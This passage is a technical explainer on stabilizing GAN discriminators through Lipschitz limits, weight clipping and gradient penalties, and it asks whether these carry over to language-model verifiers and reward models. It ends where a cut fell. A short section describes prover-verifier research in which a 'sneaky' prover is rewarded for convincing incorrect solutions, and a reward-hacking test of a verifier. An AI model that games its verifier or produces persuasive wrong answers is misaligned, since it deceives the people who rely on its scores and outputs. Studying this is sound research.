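# Lipschitz constraints, gradient penalties and spectral normalization for stabilizing discriminators, and whether they carry over to verifiers

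## How a discriminator trains a generator, and what a Lipschitz limit is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn together from real examples, most often photographs. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator gives each sample a score, high if it resembles the real examples and low if it looks generated, and the generator is trained to raise that score. GANs can produce very sharp images, but training often fails. In mode collapse, a common failure, the generator covers only part of the data and may produce nearly the same picture whatever noise it receives. Since 2017, a large share of the proposed remedies have limited the discriminator so that a small change in the picture cannot cause a large change in the score.

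Many language models now learn in a similar arrangement. One model writes a solution to a problem, a second model scores it, and the score becomes the first model's reward. This training can also fail, for instance when the first model produces wrong answers that score well. The GAN remedy therefore raises the wider question of whether limiting how sharply one network's scores can change improves the training of a network that learns from them. Answering it requires understanding how both arrangements work and defining "how sharply" exactly.

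### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random noise $z$ and outputs a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Both networks share one objective:

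$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rises when real examples get high scores, and the second rises when generated samples get low ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it, alternating $k$ updates of the discriminator with one of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, which takes the least computation.

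Suppose the generator stands still for a moment. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of its samples. The objective is then an integral over all $x$ of $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and the best value of $D(x)$ at one point does not depend on its value anywhere else. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/D = p_g/(1-D)$, and so the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

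$D^*$ is 3/4 where real examples are three times as dense as generated ones, and 1/2 where the densities match. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The best generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the optimal discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

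But the convergence proof behind this result assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and that the update changes the distribution $p_g$ itself. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs repeats the second condition, saying that the game converges if both players can change directly "in function space". Real training changes the weights of two finite networks in small steps. *Regularization Methods for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lee and Seok, 2020) adds that the generator's target keeps changing because it comes from a network that is still learning.

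The generator never sees a real example. Everything it learns about the data arrives through the discriminator, by the chain rule. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $x = G(z)$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log(1-D(G(z))) = \left(\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \log(1-D(x))$$

The last factor is a gradient with respect to the discriminator's input. For an image, it holds one number per pixel and colour channel, giving how much the loss would change if the pixel's value in that channel rose slightly. Training then adjusts the generator's weights so that the image shifts in the direction that lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this indirect route as a possible advantage, because no part of a training image passes directly into the generator's weights. But it also makes the generator depend on the discriminator's slope at the generated samples.

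Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the generator gets too little gradient early in training, when its samples are poor and $D(G(z))$ is close to 0. To see why, write $D = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is an unbounded score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ has size $D$, so at $D=0.01$ the generator gets one hundredth of a full-strength signal. They therefore trained the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimizing $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. The derivative then has size $1-D$, or 0.99 in the same example, and the equilibrium is unchanged. Most later work calls this objective the non-saturating loss.

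### The Lipschitz constant

A real-valued function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$,

$$|f(u)-f(v)| \le K\,\|u-v\|$$

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $K$ for which this holds, or the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in input that caused it. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives the example $f(x)=-x$, which has constant 1 because its output moves exactly as far as its input.

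Nobody can check every pair of images, so a second characterization, based on gradients, is more useful in practice. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm, $M$ (strictly the supremum, since no single point need attain it). Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this as a basic lemma in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proves it in two halves.

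For the first half, the total change in $f$ along the straight line from $v$ to $u$ is the slope added up along the way. The slope never exceeds $M$, so $|f(u)-f(v)| \le M\|u-v\|$. For the second half, we can start at a point where the gradient norm is arbitrarily close to $M$ and take a tiny step along the gradient. The ratio of output change to step length is then also arbitrarily close to $M$, so no smaller constant works. Because of this equality, a training procedure can control a Lipschitz constant by looking at gradients, but gradients measured at a sample of points give only a lower bound on the constant.

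For example, the sigmoid $\sigma(t)$ has derivative $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$. The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are 1/2, which happens at $t=0$. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/4. (Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper gave it as 1.) Multiplying the input by a positive factor $w$ multiplies the slope by $w$, so $\sigma(wt)$ has constant $w/4$.

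We can now compute the Lipschitz constant of an optimal discriminator. Suppose the real and generated data are numbers drawn from normal distributions with means 1 and $-1$, respectively, and the same standard deviation $s$. Substituting the two densities into the formula for $D^*$ gives $D^*(x)=\sigma(2x/s^2)$, which has Lipschitz constant $1/(2s^2)$. The table shows how the gradient that reaches a typical generated sample, at $x=-1$, changes as $s$ shrinks.

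| Standard deviation $s$ | Lipschitz constant of $D^*$ | Gradient size at $x=-1$, original loss | Gradient size at $x=-1$, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | below $10^{-80}$ | 200 |

In every row, the generated numbers must move 2 units to match the real ones. But the better the discriminator can separate the two groups, the less its gradient reflects that distance. The steep part of $D^*$ is at $x=0$, where the last row has almost no samples. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient vanishes there. The non-saturating loss, introduced in 2014 as a fix, prevents this, but its gradient grows without bound as $s$ shrinks. The function $f(x)=x$ also scores real data above generated data, and its slope is 1 in all three rows. The 2017 critic, which estimates the Wasserstein distance, is restricted to functions whose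 slope is at most 1 in absolute value.

Lee and Seok also link the limit to mode collapse. They say that the discriminator's training gradients can explode, that the discriminator then covers only a few typical samples, and that the generator comes to do the same. They call Lipschitz continuity critical to preventing this. The example above shows that an unrestricted discriminator can give the generator useless gradients, but it doesn't show whether a limit restores the missing variety.

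### Provers, verifiers and rewards

In the second arrangement, the output being judged is a piece of reasoning instead of a picture. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained one language model, the prover, to write step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems, and a second, usually much smaller one, the verifier, to score whether a solution is correct. The verifier learns from solutions whose final answers an automatic grader has checked. The prover then learns from a reward that combines the verifier's score with actual correctness. The prover is instructed to be either helpful, in which case it is rewarded for convincing correct solutions, or sneaky, in which case it is rewarded for convincing incorrect ones. The sneaky prover most resembles a GAN generator, because its solutions become training data for the next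 verifier.

A more common relative of the verifier is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses and whose scores then train a chatbot. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both kinds of judge usually learn through a loss that goes back to a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry. The model sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the score. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 3 a 95% chance. The loss for one comparison, which *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives in its standard form, is

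$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{win}})-r(y_{\text{lose}})\big)$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't change it. Kirchner and colleagues, who paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, added a small penalty on the squared score to keep the scores centred on zero. If one response always wins, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss a little more, so nothing in the formula stops the scores from drifting apart, much as nothing stopped the discriminator above from steepening.

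The prover, for its part, learns by policy gradient. "Policy" is the usual word for a model seen as a probability distribution over what it might do, here over the texts $y$ it might write in answer to a prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for a finished text. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ for any probability $\pi$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

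In practice, the model writes some solutions, the judge scores them, and the update makes each solution more likely in proportion to its reward.

Raw rewards make this update noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled solution, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of the push are informative. Subtracting a baseline from each reward reduces this noise, and the result is called the advantage. Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. Suppose four solutions to one problem score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the update makes the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, estimates advantages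 this way from several answers to the same prompt. Kirchner and colleagues likewise subtract the mean verifier score of a batch. They optimize the reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which keeps each updated policy close to the previous one.

One more term restrains the prover. The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

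$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the trained model favours texts that the reference model would almost never produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text the judge was trained on, where the judge's scores are most reliable.

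Outside that region the scores may mean little, and a prover trained to raise them can end up reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score, not for correctness. They counted the attack as a success once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. They named the set-up after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

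### A gradient or only a score

An image generator receives the discriminator's gradient, while a language model receives only the verifier's scores. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so the chain rule can carry the gradient from the discriminator back into the generator. A language model picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and a token can't be changed by a small amount. Kirchner and colleagues say they use reinforcement learning because this sampling step has no derivative.

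*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) surveys two ways of estimating a gradient, both known to statisticians long before GANs. The pathwise estimator, which GANs use, differentiates through the judge. Its variance has a bound proportional to the square of the judge's Lipschitz constant, however many parameters the learner has, so halving the constant cuts the bound to a quarter. This is a second reason to limit the constant in GANs, besides avoiding vanishing and exploding gradients. The score-function estimator, also called the policy gradient, uses only the judge's output value, so it works with any judge, even a computer program with no derivatives. Its noise depends on how widely those values vary, so it is common, according to the survey, to normalize, bound or clip them.

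If two verifiers give identical scores to the solutions a prover has sampled, the prover's update is the same, even if one verifier's scores change smoothly between those solutions and the other's change abruptly. A Lipschitz limit on a verifier can therefore help only by changing the scores of sampled solutions, whereas in a GAN it acts directly on the training signal. The limit also requires a distance between two pieces of text, which in practice means a distance between the vectors that represent their tokens inside the network. Even with such a distance, a limit is hard to impose on the usual architecture. Luo and colleagues report that standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and that the available bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of its vectors.

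## 2017: the Wasserstein critic, weight clipping and the first gradient penalty

In the example of two normal distributions above, the generator's gradient under the original loss vanished once the discriminator could tell real numbers from generated ones. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that image GANs almost always have this problem, and that it explains much of their instability. That same year, researchers replaced the discriminator with a network called the critic and limited its Lipschitz constant by weight clipping or a gradient penalty.

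### When real and generated images barely overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional image GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy quickly reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples looked remarkably good. Under the 2014 theory, the optimal discriminator's output should instead approach 1/2 as the generator improves.

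They explain this by counting dimensions. A 64×64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. If a generator starts from 100 random numbers, its images lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside that space, because the usual network layers can't add any. Photographs also seem to occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of pixel space. If two such surfaces meet, they normally do so in a set of still lower dimension, as two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points. The chance that a random image from either surface falls on the crossing is zero. Some discriminator can therefore output 1 on practically all real images and 0 on practically all generated ones, however close together the two surfaces are.

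This discriminator is useless to the generator. Its lowest possible output is 0, so wherever it is differentiable and outputs 0, it is at a minimum and its slope is zero. Real training only approximates such a discriminator, but Arjovsky and Bottou proved that an approximation is little better. If the discriminator's values and gradients are within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

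$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's images respond to its weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is about $0.01M$, and it keeps shrinking as the discriminator improves. When they measured the gradient against the newly trained discriminators, it fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates in what they called the best case. A user of the original loss therefore has to choose between an inaccurate discriminator, whose gradient no longer follows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and an accurate one with almost no gradient.

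With the non-saturating loss, the gradients in the same experiment instead grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates that used them noticeably lowered sample quality. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled this by adding independent random errors to a perfect discriminator's output and to its slope. The generator's update then involves one random error divided by another, and so has a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. They acknowledge that the two errors are not independent in practice.

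They also worked out what the non-saturating loss minimizes. With an optimal discriminator, its gradient equals that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_g, p_{\text{data}})$$

The first term is very large if the generator produces images unlike any in the data, but it barely increases if the generator leaves out some kinds of real image. The second term has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. One would expect this combination to produce good-looking samples with little variety, so the formula provides an explanation of mode collapse that doesn't depend on the discriminator being too steep.

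One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images, which thickens the two surfaces until they overlap. But the measured divergence then depends on the amount of noise. Arjovsky and Bottou suggested looking for a measure of difference that reflects how far apart the images are.

### Two parallel lines

The Wasserstein distance is such a measure. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates its advantage with two vertical lines in a plane. The real data are the points $(0,u)$, with $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The generator has a single weight, $t$, and produces the points $(t,u)$, so it has to learn $t=0$.

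The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to the equal mixture of both. As long as $t\neq 0$, the lines have no point in common. The mixture is then half as dense on the real line as the real data are, so the logarithm of the density ratio is $\log 2$ at every real point. The generated line gives the same value, and so

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\log 2 + \tfrac12\log 2 = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

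This holds at both $t=1$ and $t=0.001$. The divergence drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. Everywhere else its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, so gradient descent cannot find the solution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lines cannot guide gradient descent either, because it is infinite for every $t\neq 0$.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

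$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, a way of pairing real points $x$ with generated points $y$ that uses all the mass of both distributions. For the two lines, one plan pairs each $(0,u)$ with $(t,u)$, at an average distance of $|t|$. No plan has a smaller average distance, because the lines are $|t|$ apart horizontally. The Wasserstein distance is therefore $|t|$, which has slope 1 for positive $t$. Gradient descent on this distance moves the generator steadily towards the data.

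Real generators have millions of weights, but a similar argument covers them. Suppose the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. We can pair the old and new images that come from the same noise vector, and this pairing is one possible transport plan, so

$$W(p_\theta,p_{\theta'}) \le \mathbb{E}_z\,\|G_\theta(z)-G_{\theta'}(z)\|$$

A small change in the generator's weights moves each image only a little, so it changes the Wasserstein distance to the data only a little. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this distance is continuous in the weights and, for ordinary networks, differentiable almost everywhere. The Jensen–Shannon divergence need not be continuous, as the example of the two lines shows.

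### Where the 1-Lipschitz condition comes from

Searching through every plan for transporting a distribution of images is infeasible, so Wasserstein GANs rely on a duality theorem that replaces the search for the optimal transport plan with a search for the best scoring function. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, trace the version that GANs use back to a more general theorem with two functions. The step from that theorem to the GAN version explains the Lipschitz condition.

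Take any two functions $f$ and $g$ such that $f(x)-g(y)\le\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. For every transport plan $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_g}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(x)-g(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|x-y\|$$

The left side is therefore a lower bound on the transport cost of every plan. By Kantorovich's theorem, the highest such bound equals the minimum transport cost.

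Now hold $g$ fixed and make $f$ as large as the condition allows, which means setting $f(x)=\inf_y\,[g(y)+\|x-y\|]$. If $x$ moves by some distance, the expression in brackets changes by at most that distance for every $y$, and so does the infimum. This $f$ is therefore 1-Lipschitz. It also never exceeds $g$, because $y=x$ is one of the choices. Replacing $g$ with $f$ on the left side can then only raise the bound, and the condition on the pair becomes $f(x)-f(y)\le\|x-y\|$, which $f$ already meets. A single 1-Lipschitz function is enough:

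$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_g}[f(y)]$$

This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual. The 1 in the condition reflects that the Wasserstein distance counts one unit for each unit of mass moved one unit of distance. A limit of $K$ instead gives $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. Without a limit, the supremum would be infinite whenever the distributions differ, because one could scale $f$ up indefinitely.

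For the two lines with $t>0$, the function that assigns each point minus its horizontal position is 1-Lipschitz. It averages 0 on the real line and $-t$ on the generated one, a gap of $t$, and no other 1-Lipschitz function gives a larger gap. Its slope at the generated points has magnitude 1 whatever the distance between the lines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same function for two single points.

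### WGAN and weight clipping

The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, uses a neural network as the function $f$. This network is the critic. It has no sigmoid at the end, so its scores are unbounded, and they aren't probabilities. Training the critic raises the average score of real images minus that of generated ones. For an optimal critic $f$, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the gradient of the Wasserstein distance with respect to the generator's weights is

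$$\nabla_\theta W = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta f(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

wherever both sides exist. The generator therefore learns simply by raising the critic's score of its images, and nobody has to work out how the optimal critic would itself change in response.

The critic still has to be Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues achieved this by weight clipping, which sets any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01 after each critic update. This keeps the critic's Lipschitz constant at or below some limit $K$ that depends only on the architecture and the clipping range. They did not calculate $K$, since it only rescales the distance. Each round of training has five critic updates, each on 64 real and 64 generated images, followed by one generator update. Both networks use a learning rate of 0.00005 and the optimizer RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by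 a running average of its recent size.

An accurate critic is no longer a problem, so the critic gets five updates for each generator update. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a standard discriminator and a WGAN critic to optimality on two normal distributions. The discriminator saturated, while the critic's output was nearly linear, with a usable slope everywhere.

The main experiments in "Wasserstein GAN" generated 64×64 pictures of bedrooms. With a convolutional generator, WGAN and a standard GAN both made good images. When batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values by their average and spread over the batch) was removed and the number of filters was kept constant, the standard GAN failed to learn but WGAN still worked. With a plain four-layer generator, WGAN's images got worse, but the standard GAN's were even worse and showed clear mode collapse. The WGAN critic's loss fell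 as the images improved, while the standard GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed close to $\log 2$ or rose, even when the images were getting better. However, image quality was judged by eye, without a numerical score, and the losses of two different critics can't be compared because the factor $K$ is unknown.

Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in any of their WGAN runs. The conference version, *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), adds a test on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Standard GANs tend to jump from one cluster to another, while WGAN approximately learned all eight. Arjovsky and colleagues also argued that training the critic to optimality makes collapse impossible, because collapse comes from the generator moving its samples toward the points that a fixed critic scores highest. The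 argument assumes an optimal critic, which five updates of a clipped network may not produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes the more cautious view that Lipschitz control does not remove mode collapse.

WGAN training was also sometimes unstable with high learning rates or with a momentum optimizer, which includes an average of earlier gradients in each step. The critic's target changes whenever the generator does, so old gradients can point the wrong way. Arjovsky and colleagues found that when the loss blew up, the optimizer's step usually pointed away from the current gradient.

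The preprint "Wasserstein GAN" calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping range is wide, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which slows the critic's training. If it is narrow, gradients can vanish in a network with many layers. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou tried a few variants, such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, but the results differed little. They kept clipping because it was simple and worked well enough, and they invited others to improve on it. The conference version omits this passage.

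### Two faults in clipping

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, including Arjovsky, responded to the invitation in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), where they identified two separate faults in weight clipping.

One problem with weight clipping is that it makes critics too simple. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" showed this by training clipped critics to optimality on several small artificial datasets, with real data plus random noise as a fixed stand-in for the generator's output. The critics captured only the rough layout of the data and missed its finer structure. Most of their weights ended up at one end or the other of the permitted range.

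Petzka and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. An optimal critic always reaches the largest Lipschitz constant allowed, because if its steepest slope were below the limit, multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above 1 would give a better critic. They showed that almost no clipped networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) reach the largest constant that clipping allows. To reach it, every weight must be at one end of the clipping range, and every weight beyond the first layer must be positive. In the first layer, all the neurons must weight the inputs identically, so the critic can respond to only one number, a sum of the pixels with fixed signs. A clipped network might still represent the correct critic at a gentler slope, but the critic's objective grows with its slope, so a crude function can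 score higher if it is steep enough.

Weight clipping also makes gradients explode or vanish as they pass through the critic's layers. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on the Swiss Roll, a set of points along a spiral, with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In every case, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer.

Clipping limits each weight separately, but the slope of the critic depends on how all the weights combine. As a rough example, consider a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. If all the weights have the same sign, the layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to $0.01\times 512 = 5.12$. If the signs are random, the largest factor is about $0.01\times 2\sqrt{512}\approx 0.45$. Over twelve such layers, the first factor compounds to about 300 million and the second to less than one ten-thousandth,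 although both networks satisfy the same clipping limit.

Arjovsky and colleagues used batch normalization in the critic throughout, which hides part of the problem. Gulrajani and colleagues found that very deep clipped critics often failed to converge even with batch normalization. They saw similar problems when they limited the overall size of the weights or added a loss term that shrinks them.

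### The gradient penalty

A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient norm never exceeds 1, so Gulrajani and colleagues controlled the gradient directly. They aimed for a norm of exactly 1 because of a property of the optimal critic $f^*$.

Let $y$ be a generated point and $x$ the real point that an optimal transport plan pairs with it. Duality implies that $f^*(x)-f^*(y)=\|x-y\|$ for almost all such pairs, so the score rises by exactly the length of the straight line from $y$ to $x$. The score can't rise faster than 1 per unit of distance, so if it rose more slowly anywhere on the line, the total rise would be too small. Its slope along the line is therefore 1 at every point. Where $f^*$ is differentiable on the line, its gradient norm can't exceed 1, so the gradient must be a unit vector pointing along the line towards $x$.

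The resulting method, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_g}[f(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

To obtain each point $\hat x$, the algorithm draws a real image $x$, a generated image $y$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and computes $\hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)y$, a random point on the line between the two images. The penalty is called one-centred because its target norm is 1. Gulrajani and colleagues used $\lambda=10$ in all their experiments. *CANMentor* (2026), an intrusion-detection system for the networks that connect a car's electronics, trains its generator with the same loss.

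| Default setting | WGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the critic | weights clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01 | gradient penalty with weight 10 |
| Critic updates per generator update | 5 | 5 |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | Adam, with momentum switched off |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch normalization in the critic | yes | no |

Batch normalization is incompatible with the gradient penalty because it makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch. The penalty measures how an image's score changes as that image changes, which requires the score to depend on that image alone. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalization instead, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each image.

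The penalty also increases the computation needed for training, because it requires differentiating twice. For example, a tiny critic $f(x)=a\,\phi(bx)$, with weights $a$ and $b$ and activation function $\phi$, has slope $ab\,\phi'(bx)$. The penalty contains this slope, so updating $b$ requires the slope's derivative with respect to $b$, which involves the second derivative $\phi''$. In a large network, this means computing the critic's gradient with respect to the image, then differentiating through that whole computation with respect to the weights.

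On a synthetic dataset, *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* (2019) measured up to 30% fewer training iterations per second with the gradient penalty than with clipping. For GANs built on differential equations, *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) puts the penalty's extra time at about 50%. It prefers a careful form of clipping, partly because the penalty requires differentiating twice, which can also add numerical errors large enough to ruin training. Clipping adds almost no computation, which Luo and colleagues consider its main advantage.

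The second derivative also limits the choice of activation function. ReLUs caused no trouble in practice, even though a ReLU has no second derivative at its corner. Gulrajani and colleagues could not train networks with exponential linear units (ELUs), whose slope is continuous but has a corner, though a very similar, smoother function worked.

The penalty guarantees less than clipping, which ensures that the critic has some finite Lipschitz constant, even if a poorly chosen one. *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) points out that a gradient penalty gives no such guarantee, and combines the two, using a wide clipping range to keep the constant finite. The penalty acts only at the sampled blends, as *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes, so the critic can be steeper elsewhere.

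Even at the sampled points, the slope will usually exceed 1. Suppose all real data sit at 0 and all generated data at a distance $d$, and the critic is $f(x)=-kx$. Its loss is $-kd+\lambda(k-1)^2$, which is lowest at

$$k=1+\frac{d}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=10$, the best slope is 1.1 when $d=2$ and 2 when $d=20$, so the critic's loss no longer measures the Wasserstein distance exactly. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne, 2021) showed that this loss corresponds to a different transport problem, in which moving mass costs more along crowded routes.

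### What the penalty made trainable

Gulrajani and colleagues tested the method mainly on many different networks. They drew 200 random variants of the DCGAN architecture, which differed in depth (from 4 to 20 layers), number of filters, activation function and normalization. They trained each variant on 32×32 images, once as a standard GAN and once with WGAN-GP, and counted a run as successful if its Inception score exceeded some threshold. This score uses an image classifier to measure how recognizable single images are and how varied the whole set is, and higher is better. An ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24.

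| Inception score above | Only standard GAN succeeded | Only WGAN-GP succeeded | Both succeeded | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 192 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |
| 8 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 165 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

At a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP trained 189 of the 200 networks and the standard GAN trained 42. At 7, close to the DCGAN's own score, the figures were 109 and 6. This is strong evidence that WGAN-GP tolerates a wider range of networks, but Gulrajani and colleagues say they designed the set to show the method working, not as a fair sample of useful architectures. The two methods also differed in the loss, the penalty, the optimizer settings and, in many of the variants, the critic's normalization, so we can't tell from the counts which of these differences mattered, or whether adding the penalty to a standard GAN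 would have helped as much.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compared four methods on bedroom images, using a DCGAN and six other architectures, including one with 101-layer networks. Only WGAN-GP trained all seven architectures with the same settings. WGAN with clipping, the standard GAN and a GAN with a squared-error loss each became unstable or suffered mode collapse on at least one.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, WGAN-GP learned faster and reached a higher Inception score than clipped WGAN with the same optimizer and learning rate. Switching to Adam with a higher learning rate improved the results further. WGAN-GP took longer than a DCGAN with the same architecture to reach a comparable score, but its score then fluctuated less. Better pictures came from larger networks that had been hard to train before. A deep network with the penalty reached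 an Inception score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10, the highest at the time for a model trained without category labels.

In another experiment, closer to language models, Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN to write 32-character snippets of English. For each position, the generator outputs a list of probabilities, one per character. It passes these lists straight to the critic, skipping the discrete step of picking a character, so the critic's gradient can reach the generator. In real text, each list has a single 1 and the rest zeros. An ordinary discriminator can soon learn to reject anything else, and its gradient then carries no information, but a Lipschitz critic's gradient still points towards real text. The output contained many spelling errors but reflected some of the statistics of English. Gulrajani and colleagues could not get comparable results with a standard GAN, and they said it was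 unclear whether their approach would work beyond a toy model.

The penalty did not stop the critic from overfitting. With only 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, the critic's estimate of the distance between real and generated images rose on the training images while it fell on held-out ones. Once the critic overfits, the loss no longer reliably indicates image quality. Although the loss settled in a large experiment on bedroom images, WGAN-GP can fail to converge even if training starts close to an equilibrium. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses this weakness.

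### Penalizing only slopes above 1

The Lipschitz condition sets only a maximum slope, but WGAN-GP also penalizes slopes below 1. Petzka and colleagues argued, for two reasons, that the unit-gradient result does not justify this extra penalty.

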